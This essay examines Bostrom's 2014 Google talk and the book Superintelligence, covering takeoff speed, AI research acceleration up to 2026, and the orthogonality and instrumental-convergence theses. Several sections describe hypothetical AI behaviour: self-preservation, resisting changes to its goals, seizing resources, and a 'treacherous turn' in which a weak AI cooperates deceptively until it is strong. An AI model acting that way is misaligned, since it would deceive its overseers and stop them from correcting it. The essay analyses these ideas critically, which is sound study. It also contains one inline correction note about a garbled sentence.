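# Nick Bostrom's 2014 Google Talk on Superintelligence

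## The event, the speaker and the book

In September 2014 the Swedish-born philosopher Nick Bostrom, a professor at the University of Oxford, spoke at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, about his new book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. In it he argues that people may one day build machines far more intelligent than themselves, that such machines could escape human control, and that people must work to prevent this before the machines exist. Google recorded the talk and put it on YouTube.

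### The talk and its recording

Bostrom's Google talk was part of a book tour. The Future of Humanity Institute (2014), the Oxford research centre that he directed, announced seven American events between 3 and 12 September, followed by others in Britain and Germany. It scheduled the Google talk for 1 pm on 11 September, two days after a visit to Microsoft Research and a day before a lecture in Berkeley. The schedule shows only what was planned, but the tour seems to have followed it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Nick Bostrom* (2014), the Harvard stop took place on 4 September, as announced, and the Berkeley lecture also went ahead that month.

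Bostrom spoke in Google's in-house speaker series, in which authors and other guests address employees and the company posts the recordings online. The series began as Authors@Google and later became Talks at Google, which is why the video appears under both names. According to Integral Options' *Nick Bostrom* (2014), a blog post that reproduces the video's description, Google published the recording on 22 September and Boris Debic hosted the talk. Audience questions start about 45 minutes in.

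That video is the primary record of what Bostrom said at Google, but there are also records of his talks at other stops. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley that works on the risks of advanced AI, hosted his lecture there, and MIRI (2014) reported that C-SPAN's BookTV had released a video and a transcript. Oxford's podcast site has a recording of his October talk at the Oxford Martin School (Bostrom, 2015), which runs just under 72 minutes. 33rd Square's *Nick Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) quotes a few sentences from a talk at the Royal Society of Arts in London.

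One listener wrote that November that Bostrom gave roughly the same condensed summary of the book at each talk, so any step of the argument that appears in both the book and the Berkeley transcript was very probably in the Google talk too. The same can't be assumed of particular sentences, jokes or examples. Bostrom may also have cut some material at Google, where the questions begin about 45 minutes into the recording, compared with nearly 52 minutes at Oxford and nearly 54 at Berkeley, though longer introductions may account for some of that gap. Each audience asked its own questions, so only the Google video can show what Google's staff wanted to know.

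### Bostrom and his institute

Bostrom was 41 when he gave the talk. According to *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), he came across a library book of nineteenth-century German philosophy as a teenager, left school to study at home, and then took a first degree that combined philosophy and mathematics with logic and artificial intelligence. He went on to postgraduate work in philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience. In 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, a group for people who want to use technology to radically extend human lifespans and abilities. By 2001 he was writing about "existential risks", dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and he counted machine intelligence among them. In 2003 he published the argument that we might be living in a computer simulation.

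Bostrom's transhumanism is useful context for the book. He wanted a great deal of powerful technology, but he worried that superintelligence could go wrong in a way that nobody would have a chance to correct.

In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, gave Oxford more than £70 million. A small part of that money paid for what Bostrom named the Future of Humanity Institute, which began with a few researchers who had three years of funding and no duty to teach. Their early work dealt mainly with the ethics of human enhancement. Bostrom turned more of his attention to AI in the early 2010s, as research in the field picked up. He was then writing a book about catastrophic risks in general, and Ough reports that its chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became the whole project. Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States in September, in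 time for the American tour. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) called it "a dense meditation on artificial intelligence". The institute closed in April 2024, after years of friction with the university's philosophy faculty.

### Google and AI in 2014

The audience at Google had a large stake in the subject. In January 2014 the company had bought DeepMind, a London company whose founders wanted to build general-purpose learning systems. At the end of 2012 it had hired Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularize the idea of a technological "singularity". A host at the Council on Foreign Relations introduced Kurzweil as a director of engineering who led a Google team on machine intelligence and language understanding. He attended Bostrom's talk and asked the first question.

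In the opening chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) avoids Kurzweil's term "singularity" because people have used it in too many senses and it has acquired techno-utopian connotations. He also chooses not to base his argument on growth curves. In the same chapter, he calls Google's search engine arguably the greatest AI system yet built.

The rest of that chapter surveys what AI could and couldn't do at the time. Machines could already beat the best humans at checkers, backgammon, chess, Scrabble and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Speech recognition worked well enough that Bostrom used it to draft fragments of the book. Machine translation was imperfect but usable, and border posts in Europe and Australia ran automated face recognition. Machines still struggled with things that people find easy, such as making sense of a visual scene or steering a robot through an ordinary environment,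 and they lacked common sense. Many researchers thought that understanding language as well as an adult does was "AI-complete", or about as hard as building a machine with general human intelligence.

In the chapter, Bostrom wrote that programs playing the board game Go had reached the level of a very strong amateur and were improving by about one rank a year. He reckoned that if that rate continued, they might beat the world champion in about a decade. Progress was much faster than that. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Google, which hosted Bostrom's talk, already owned DeepMind when he gave it.

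### What "superintelligence" means

Almost every system in Bostrom's survey was narrow, meaning it was good at one kind of task and useless outside it. Chess is his main example. Programmers found a special-purpose algorithm that plays superb chess on fast hardware but can do nothing else. In the 1950s, several experts had thought a machine would need something close to general intelligence to play at the highest level.

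Bostrom defines *superintelligence* as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess engine doesn't qualify because it greatly exceeds humans in only one domain. *Human-level machine intelligence* is a machine that can do most human intellectual work about as well as a typical person. Such a machine could replace a typical bookkeeper, translator or programmer, but it wouldn't be superintelligent because it wouldn't greatly outperform people. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't require consciousness or a computer, so a sufficiently enhanced biological brain would also qualify.

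The midpoint is the least secure of these ideas. Computers already outdo people at arithmetic and recall, so a machine that reached the typical human level in its weakest areas would be far above it in others. Bostrom acknowledges that some of the experts whose interviews he drew on found the idea of a "human level" ill-defined or misleading. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* goes further and treats any such threshold as an arbitrary line on a steep but continuous slope. This objection is fair but limited. An unclear midpoint makes it hard to say when the passage to superintelligence begins, which Bostrom calls the *takeoff*, but it does not make superintelligence itself any less strange or important.

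### The gorilla argument

Bostrom's case begins with animals rather than computers. It has four steps:

1. Humans dominate the Earth because of their brains and not because of their strength.
2. The fate of the gorillas therefore depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves.
3. If machines came to surpass humans in general intelligence, humanity's fate would depend on the machines in the same way.
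4. Humans have one advantage, which is that they get to make the first move.

This version comes from the description that accompanies Google's video. C2ST, the science council that hosted the Chicago stop, used the same sentences about gorillas and the first move on its own page. They are standard promotional text for the book, so they show how Bostrom's publisher presented the argument, not what he said in the talk.

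Bostrom had held this view about brains for years. "Intelligence is a big deal," he wrote in *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay that shares the book's title. The essay credits the human brain with the social organization and accumulated technology on which modern civilization rests. In the book he adds that the changes in brain size and neural organization that set our ancestors apart from the other great apes were relatively minor. In a later TED talk (transcript on Amara), he concluded that if small changes to the thing that does the thinking produced everything we care about, further changes to it could have enormous consequences.

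The gorilla analogy holds best as a point about power. People destroy gorillas' habitat as a side effect of clearing forest for farms and mines, not out of hatred. Gorillas cannot understand the plans that endanger them, let alone change them. A machine that stood in the same relation to us could harm us without being hostile.

The gorilla comparison is weaker as a point about intelligence. A lone human in the forest does not dominate a gorilla. It takes a large society with guns, chainsaws and a few thousand years of stored knowledge, and Bostrom's own figures show how long that took to build. He writes that in early prehistory, humanity needed about a million years to expand its productive capacity enough to support another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC the same growth took two centuries, and today it takes ninety minutes. Most of humanity's power came long after its brains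 evolved, through farming, denser populations and specialized trades. So the step from "smarter" to "in charge" is less direct than the slogan suggests. A defender can reply that a machine would not have to start from scratch, since it could read what humans have already written and copy itself as often as the hardware allowed. That reply seems to me not to depend on the comparison with apes, and it has to be supported by facts about computers.

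[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "That reply makes no appeal to apes, and it has to stand on facts about computers."]

The comparison also fails in that gorillas did not design humans or have any say in what humans would want, whereas people will design at least the first of the machines. Bostrom builds this difference into his argument as the "first move". His conclusion that our fate would depend on the machines does not mean that they would destroy us, and some gorillas survive today because people decided to protect them. To show that this dependence is dangerous, Bostrom needs a further argument about what goals the machines would have.

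### The sparrows and the owl

Bostrom's *The unfinished fable of the sparrows* (2014), which opens the book and explains the owl on its cover, is about how to use that first move. Some sparrows, tired from building nests, imagine how easy life would be with an owl to help them look after their old and their young and watch for the cat. Pastus, the elder bird, proposes that they find an owlet or an egg. Only Scronkfinkle, a one-eyed sparrow "with a fretful temperament", asks whether they should first learn how to tame an owl. Pastus answers that taming sounds very difficult and that finding an egg will be difficult enough, so they should start with the egg. The flock flies off, but two or three sparrows stay behind to work on taming. They soon find that it is as difficult as Pastus said, especially with no owl to practise on. The story stops while they are still working, afraid that the flock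 will return before they have an answer.

Scronkfinkle does not oppose having an owl, but unlike Pastus, he wants the sparrows to learn how to tame one before they bring it home. Bostrom takes the same position on superintelligence. The remaining sparrows' problem represents what Bostrom calls the *control problem*, which is how to ensure that a superintelligence does what its makers intend.

Some readers have found the fable unfair to Pastus. They argue that engineers build an AI from scratch and might build it tame, whereas sparrows have to take an owl as they find it. They also think the sensible way to learn about owls is to raise some, study them while they are small, and kill any that look dangerous before they grow. This view has some merit, since much of engineering proceeds by testing small versions first, and it is hard to study a creature nobody has seen. But the method assumes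 that a young owl's behaviour is a good guide to an adult's, and that owlets grow slowly enough for the sparrows to learn from one before it can overpower them.

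## Paths to superintelligence and the speed of the transition

Whether people could learn to control a superintelligence by studying an early version depends on how fast it develops, which depends on what kind of system it is. In the book, Bostrom first asks how people might produce a superintelligence, and then how long the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence would take.

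### The five paths

Bostrom distinguishes five paths: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organizations.

One path is artificial intelligence, in which programmers write software that learns and reasons. Bostrom thinks this is possible mainly because evolution produced human intelligence without the foresight that engineers have. He doesn't think engineers could simply rerun evolution on a computer, because he estimates that the necessary computing power would stay out of reach even after another century of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He prefers Alan Turing's 1950 idea of building something like a child's mind and educating it. Bostrom's version, the "seed AI", would also redesign itself as it learned. Nobody in 2014 knew which design would work, so a clever programmer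 might have found the missing insight soon, or it might have taken many decades.

Whole brain emulation would create machine intelligence by copying a brain in software. Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them under powerful microscopes. Software would trace the neurons and their connections in the images, then combine that map with models of how each type of neuron behaves. A large computer would run the result. This approach needs little new theory about intelligence but far better microscopes, image analysis and hardware. Biologists had mapped the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* by the 1980s, but nearly thirty years later nobody had a working emulation of the worm. Bostrom did not expect this path to succeed within about fifteen years.

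Biological enhancement would improve living brains, and Bostrom's main example is embryo selection during fertility treatment. With Carl Shulman, he estimated that if geneticists knew enough about the relevant genes, choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 11.5 IQ points, and choosing the best of a hundred would add about 18.8, only seven points more. Laboratories might get further by deriving eggs and sperm from stem cells and selecting over many generations without raising children in between. The final generation would still need about twenty years to grow up. Their neurons would still fire at most a couple of hundred times a second, while an ordinary processor in 2014 ran at about two billion cycles a second. Bostrom thought biological enhancement could produce a weak form of superintelligence, but he expected its main effect to be smarter scientists, who would speed up work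 on machines.

A brain-computer interface connects the nervous system directly to a machine, usually through electrodes in the brain. Bostrom thought it an unlikely route to superintelligence. Surgery risks bleeding and infection, and a healthy person can get most of the same benefits from a screen and a keyboard. The retina already sends the brain nearly ten million bits a second, and the bottleneck is making sense of that information, which a faster connection would not speed up.

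Networks and organizations could become more intelligent through better communication, better institutions and software that helps people pool what they know. Scientific research already works this way. But people hide information, defend their own interests and think no faster than they used to. Bostrom allowed that such a collective might eventually count as weakly superintelligent, but he thought it more likely to help people make progress on the other paths.

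Bostrom concluded that artificial intelligence would probably be the first path to reach superintelligence, but that whole brain emulation had some chance of getting there sooner. He also argued that having several paths makes it more likely that people will reach superintelligence by one of them. This is true, but by his own account only artificial intelligence and emulation lead far beyond the human range.

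### The expert survey

Bostrom took his evidence on dates from a survey that he and the philosopher Vincent Müller conducted in 2012 and 2013. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes the survey in full. Müller and Bostrom invited participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI (PT-AI), participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (EETN) and 100 of the field's most-cited living authors (TOP100).

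They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to give the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They also asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty years of that point. The table gives the median answers.

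| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| EETN | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

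The average date for a 50 percent chance was 2081, four decades after the median, because some respondents gave very distant years. That average excludes the seven respondents who answered "never" for the 50 percent mark. For the 90 percent mark, 28 answered "never".

Only 31 percent of those invited replied, and more than two-fifths of the replies came from the AGI conferences, which attract people who think general AI is a practical aim. Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted events for two of the four groups. They also counted anyone who belonged to two groups once in each. People who thought the whole idea was confused had little reason to answer. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, refused to answer and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers. Nothing in those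 answers suggested that the experts who hadn't replied expected later dates, but three answers are too few to rule that out.

The most-cited researchers' median date for a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2050, only ten years later than the AGI conference group's. The groups disagreed much more about how soon superintelligence would follow. The researchers gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving within thirty years, and the AGI group gave it 90 percent. The survey therefore supports Bostrom better on the date than on the speed of the transition. Müller and Bostrom said they wanted to gauge perceptions, not to produce well-founded predictions.

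### From human level to superintelligence

When machines will reach human-level intelligence is a separate question from how long the step from there to superintelligence will take. Someone who thinks human-level machines are a century away can still expect the next step to take a week. Bostrom disagreed with his respondents on both questions. He thought they had put too little probability on late dates for human-level machines, and he considered a quick passage to superintelligence more likely than they did.

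Bostrom classes a takeoff as slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. A faster takeoff leaves people less time to notice and correct mistakes.

Bostrom thought a slow takeoff improbable, partly because he believed people misjudge the scale of intelligence. In a TED talk excerpted on the website of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, he said people tend to picture intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He argued that the two brains are almost identical from a machine designer's point of view, so a program that took decades to match the village idiot might pass Einstein very soon afterwards.

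He also thought a human-level machine would have many easy ways to improve, through extra hardware and humanity's stored knowledge. Success would attract money and talent, and eventually the machine would contribute to its own development.

Economic history gave Bostrom another reason to take sudden acceleration seriously. The economist Robin Hanson had estimated that the world economy doubled about every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. After another speedup of similar size, the economy would double about every two weeks. Two transitions are too few to establish a law, and Bostrom did not base his argument on them, but they show that growth can hold steady for a very long time and then speed up a hundredfold or more.

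### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom puts the argument into a formula:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted effort put into making a system more intelligent. It can come from the project that builds the system, from the rest of the world, or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point after which the system's own work drives most of its further progress.

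This example uses invented numbers to show how much depends on recalcitrance, and it is not a forecast. A system's intelligence, *I*, starts at 1, and *t* is time in years.

| Effort | Recalcitrance | Equation | Solution | Intelligence after 0.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | dI/dt = 1 | 1 + t | 1.9 |
| Grows with I | Constant | dI/dt = I | e^t | about 2.5 |
| Grows with I | Falls as 1/I | dI/dt = I² | 1/(1 − t) | 10 |
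| Grows with I | Rises as I | dI/dt = 1 | 1 + t | 1.9 |
| Grows with I | Rises as I² | dI/dt = 1/I | √(1 + 2t) | about 1.7 |

When recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the system puts more effort into improving itself and also becomes easier to improve. Its intelligence reaches 10 after 0.9 years and 100 after 0.99 years, and diverges at one year. No real machine can become infinitely intelligent, so some physical or practical limit would have to slow the growth before then.

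The last two rows include just as much self-improvement. But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra effort only cancels the extra difficulty, and progress is no faster than with constant effort. If recalcitrance rises faster than that, progress slows down. Self-improvement alone is therefore not enough for an intelligence explosion.

Early measurements would do little to distinguish these cases, because after a tenth of a year all five systems have an intelligence between 1.09 and 1.12. Intelligence also has no agreed unit, and a curve that looks explosive on one scale can look straight on another. Bostrom had reasons to expect low recalcitrance near the human level but no measurement of it, so a sceptic can accept his formula and still reject his conclusion.

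### The case for a gradual takeoff

Hanson, whose growth figures Bostrom used, was one such sceptic. He debated the question in 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and returned to it in 2014 in *I Still Don't Get Foom*, a response to Bostrom's book ("foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff). In his view, a capable mind depends on many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, and no single insight supplies them all. Innovation usually consists of small gains spread across many firms, which copy from and trade with one another. To get far ahead of the rest of the world, one project would have to innovate more than everyone else combined.

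Hanson expected brain emulations to speed up growth enormously, with the economy doubling every month or so. But he doubted that one machine in one laboratory would cause such a speedup alone.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already have had large effects. He defined a slow takeoff as world output doubling over a four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period. That could easily be a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definitions, so the two men could expect much the same events and still disagree about whether to call them slow.

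Christiano also answered the argument from apes. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build machines, so our ancestors could easily make large gains in those abilities once selection began to favour them. AI developers try to make every generation of their systems useful, so fewer easy gains should remain.

Yudkowsky replied that small differences can have enormous effects near a threshold. The reaction in a nuclear pile dies away if each fission sets off slightly less than one more on average, but grows exponentially if it sets off slightly more than one. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying human games and within three days could beat the earlier version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. Hanson thought one narrow game was poor evidence about how many tools a general mind would need.

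### Evidence from 2026

Of the five paths, artificial intelligence is far ahead. The leading systems are large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data. Few of the survey's respondents would have been surprised that AI led, but they were less sure which methods would work. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches might contribute most, 48 percent chose cognitive science, between 35 and 40 percent chose neural networks, and similar shares chose faster hardware and large datasets. None of the most-cited researchers chose whole brain emulation, but 46 percent of the AGI group did.

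The best-known measure of the speed of AI progress is the "time horizon" used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025, METR put the longest horizon at about 50 minutes and reported a doubling about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. It also reports that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

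The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. In March 2026, METR estimated one model's horizon at about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026) pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way.

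Growth is exponential when the doubling time is constant and faster than exponential when it shrinks. These figures are still far from the illustration's explosive case, in which the growth rate rises in proportion to intelligence. Horizons have grown about thirtyfold since March 2025, while the growth rate has roughly doubled. The comparison is rough, because the tasks have changed and a time horizon isn't a measure of intelligence. Part of the gain must also come from extra money and chips rather than AI improving AI.

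The models do less well where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. But they are improving on such tasks too. METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while it rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

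OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model.

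OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time at tasks of a few hours, while models in METR's tests succeed at the same rate at tasks of more than a day. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at 80 percent success. It finds that horizons projected from METR's data are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google, and that the gap with OpenAI widened between June and October. This is strong evidence that METR's horizons don't describe ordinary research work, but weaker evidence for a slow takeoff, since OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate in seven months.

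The most direct evidence on self-improvement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gave METR access to internal data and staff. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement) that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

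In Bostrom's terms, optimization power has begun to grow with the system, and recalcitrance hasn't yet risen enough to cancel the effect. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR acknowledged that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds is hard to establish from a single doubling in the pace of research, which could be a one-off gain, part of exponential growth, or part of growth that diverges in finite time.

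The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects no intelligence explosion even if AI takes over every task that people can specify. Humans would still do the work that is hard to specify, and their pace would limit overall progress. He points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code but releases are only moderately faster. METR's results on judgment fit his account. Its findings at Anthropic fit it less well, since they suggest that overall progress has sped up while people still do the work that is hard to specify.

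So far, events have matched Christiano's expectations more closely than a fast takeoff. Useful but flawed systems came first and have improved publicly over years. Hanson was right that several companies would stay close to one another, but a single general method has produced systems that can program, do mathematics and carry out parts of AI research, which is hard to reconcile with his view of a mind as built from many separate tools. A fast takeoff is still possible, because Bostrom measures takeoff from human-level machine intelligence, which today's uneven models have not clearly reached. A takeoff lasting decades has become harder to defend, because it would require progress to slow sharply just as machines take over more of the research.

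## Machine goals and the control problem

The speed of a takeoff determines how long people would have to correct a mistake, but whether there is one depends on the machine's goals. Bostrom's argument about those goals rests on the orthogonality thesis, about which goals an intelligent machine could have, and the instrumental convergence thesis, about how it would pursue them. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues for both, and the book repeats them almost word for word.

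### The orthogonality thesis

An agent's final goal is what it pursues as an end in itself. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that, in principle, an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. Bostrom calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". A brilliant machine might care only about calculating the digits of pi, or about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

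Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end. The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a machine that could modify itself and whose main goal was to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute, concedes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that cases like these make the thesis false if taken literally. He defends a narrower version that excludes goals too complex to use and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence.

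One of his arguments for the thesis starts with a machine that only answers questions about the consequences of actions. Anyone who had one could connect it to a less intelligent machine with any goal. The less intelligent machine would ask which action best served its goal, then take that action. Together they would amount to a superintelligence with that goal. To reject the thesis, a critic has to explain why nobody could ever build the question-answering machine.

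The thesis is only about what is possible, not how likely a real machine is to have a strange or dangerous goal. Bostrom notes that it also doesn't make any particular goal easy to install, including one that respects people. He uses it to show that a machine's intelligence is no reason to assume it will be kind.

### Moral truths

Some philosophers believe there are moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would recognize and act on. If they are right, the sand-counting machine would eventually see that it shouldn't harm people to count sand.

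David Hume thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. This view supports Bostrom's argument, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Even if some moral beliefs motivate by themselves, a machine might have a stronger desire that overrides them, or might lack the faculty needed to grasp them fully. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be superb at planning.

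This reply works partly by definition, because the paper equates intelligence with skill at reaching goals. The book defines superintelligence more broadly, to cover virtually all domains of interest, presumably including moral philosophy. Such a machine could surely follow an ethical argument. Whether following it would change the machine's behavior is still disputed, and many people understand that fraud is wrong but commit it anyway. Armstrong adds that a designer with immoral goals would try hard to stop a machine from drifting towards moral ones. All superintelligences would converge on morality only if every such attempt failed.

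### Possible minds and likely minds

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wants to build general AI, thinks the thesis may well be true but is mostly beside the point. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, observes that the laws of thermodynamics would in principle allow a person's head to turn into a three-headed robotic chicken, but nobody worries about that. He wants to know which goals real machines are likely to have. A machine's mind will develop from how engineers build it, teach it and work with it, rather than being picked at random from all possible minds. He also doubts that intelligence comes in simple levels, since some kinds of mind may suit some goals better than others.

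Goertzel is right that the variety of possible minds doesn't show that a machine will probably be indifferent to people. The thesis doesn't include that prediction, so his objection hardly weakens it. The objection is stronger against a remark at the end of Bostrom's paper, that a superintelligence interested only in pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one with humane values. Today's most capable systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and a developer would have to make a deliberate effort to give one such an alien goal. But human influence on a machine's goals doesn't guarantee that they will be the ones people intended.

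### The instrumental convergence thesis

Bostrom thinks people could predict some of a machine's instrumental goals, which it would pursue because they help with something else, even if it could have almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that achieving some of these instrumental goals would improve an agent's chances of reaching its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom discusses five such goals.

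An agent usually has a reason for *self-preservation*, even if it doesn't fear death or value its life, because it can do more to achieve a future goal if it still exists. A program that could copy itself might have no reason to preserve any particular copy.

*Goal-content integrity* means keeping one's present final goals. A machine with the goal of counting sand can predict that it will count less sand if someone changes its goal to counting stars, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Bostrom allows that an agent might still alter its own goals so that others could trust its promises, or because it wanted to become a different kind of agent. People sometimes do something similar when they decide to have a child, knowing they will come to love the child for its own sake.

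*Cognitive enhancement* helps an agent make better decisions, though the improvement is not always worth the resources it takes. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a good rock, then attaches itself for life and digests part of its own brain.

*Technological perfection* is the search for more efficient ways to turn what an agent has into what it values. What counts as an improvement depends on the agent's goals. Mechanized looms made textile production more efficient, but they threatened handloom weavers, who had good reasons to oppose them.

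*Resource acquisition* matters because almost any project, even a modest one, can use more matter, energy or computing power. A machine that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then use further resources to check the count repeatedly. Bostrom adds that an agent might not find expansion worthwhile if its technology made expansion difficult or if it had equally powerful rivals.

Goertzel objects that a "wide range" of goals could mean 90 percent of them or 0.01 percent, and that nobody knows enough to say which. He also suspects Bostrom of projecting the habits of evolved animals onto machines. He argues that the winners of a contest between powerful AIs might be those that build successors quite unlike themselves, with different goals.

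The complaint about numbers is fair. The charge of projection is weaker, because Bostrom reasons from what planning requires, not from biology. If machines that had abandoned their original goals won such a contest, people would have no obvious reason to feel safer.

### The Riemann hypothesis example

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points where a certain mathematical function equals zero. Those points help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. In the book, Bostrom imagines an AI that is given the task of evaluating the hypothesis and turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing. A version confined to the Earth is enough to show the reasoning.

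If the machine's only final goal were to settle the hypothesis correctly, more computing power would improve its chances. The Earth contains a great deal of matter that could be made into computers. People are using that matter and might interfere, and the machine's goal would give it no reason to avoid harming them.

Finding a proof wouldn't necessarily stop the machine. Suppose it calculates a 99.99 percent probability that its proof is correct, and could raise that to 99.9999 percent by converting the Earth into computers and checking again. A person would think the gain absurdly small compared with the loss of the Earth. But the machine's goal puts no value on the Earth, so it would go ahead with the conversion.

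In November 2026, AI did help prove the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, and independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs. Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI".

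The proof is a sign of how capable AI has become, but it neither confirms nor refutes Bostrom's example. Claude worked on a task with a mathematician. It had no means of taking over a planet, and nobody had made the hypothesis its only final goal. Its good behaviour is therefore no evidence of how a machine with both that power and that goal would behave, and its success at mathematics is no evidence that such a machine will exist. According to Williams, the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs have unnoticed bugs. People can accept that much doubt, but the machine in Bostrom's example would still have a reason to use the Earth to rule out those bugs.

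### From the theses to catastrophe

Both theses could be true without any disaster following. Bostrom's conclusion also needs at least these four premises:

1. People build a machine that pursues a final goal persistently and in many different situations.
2. That goal, pursued without limit, conflicts with human welfare.
3. The machine becomes powerful enough to get its way against people and other machines, which is more likely if the takeoff is fast.
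4. Nobody discovers and corrects the problem before then.

Bostrom supports the last premise by describing a "treacherous turn". A weak machine with bad goals would have a reason to cooperate with people until it was strong enough not to need them, so its good behaviour while weak would be poor evidence of how it would behave later. This is his answer to readers who wanted the sparrows to raise a few owlets and see how they turned out. Goertzel grants that such a turn is possible but sees no reason to think it especially likely, and suggests that researchers look for the conditions that produce it in less intelligent systems. He also objects that Bostrom titled the chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" when its arguments show only that nobody can rule doom out.

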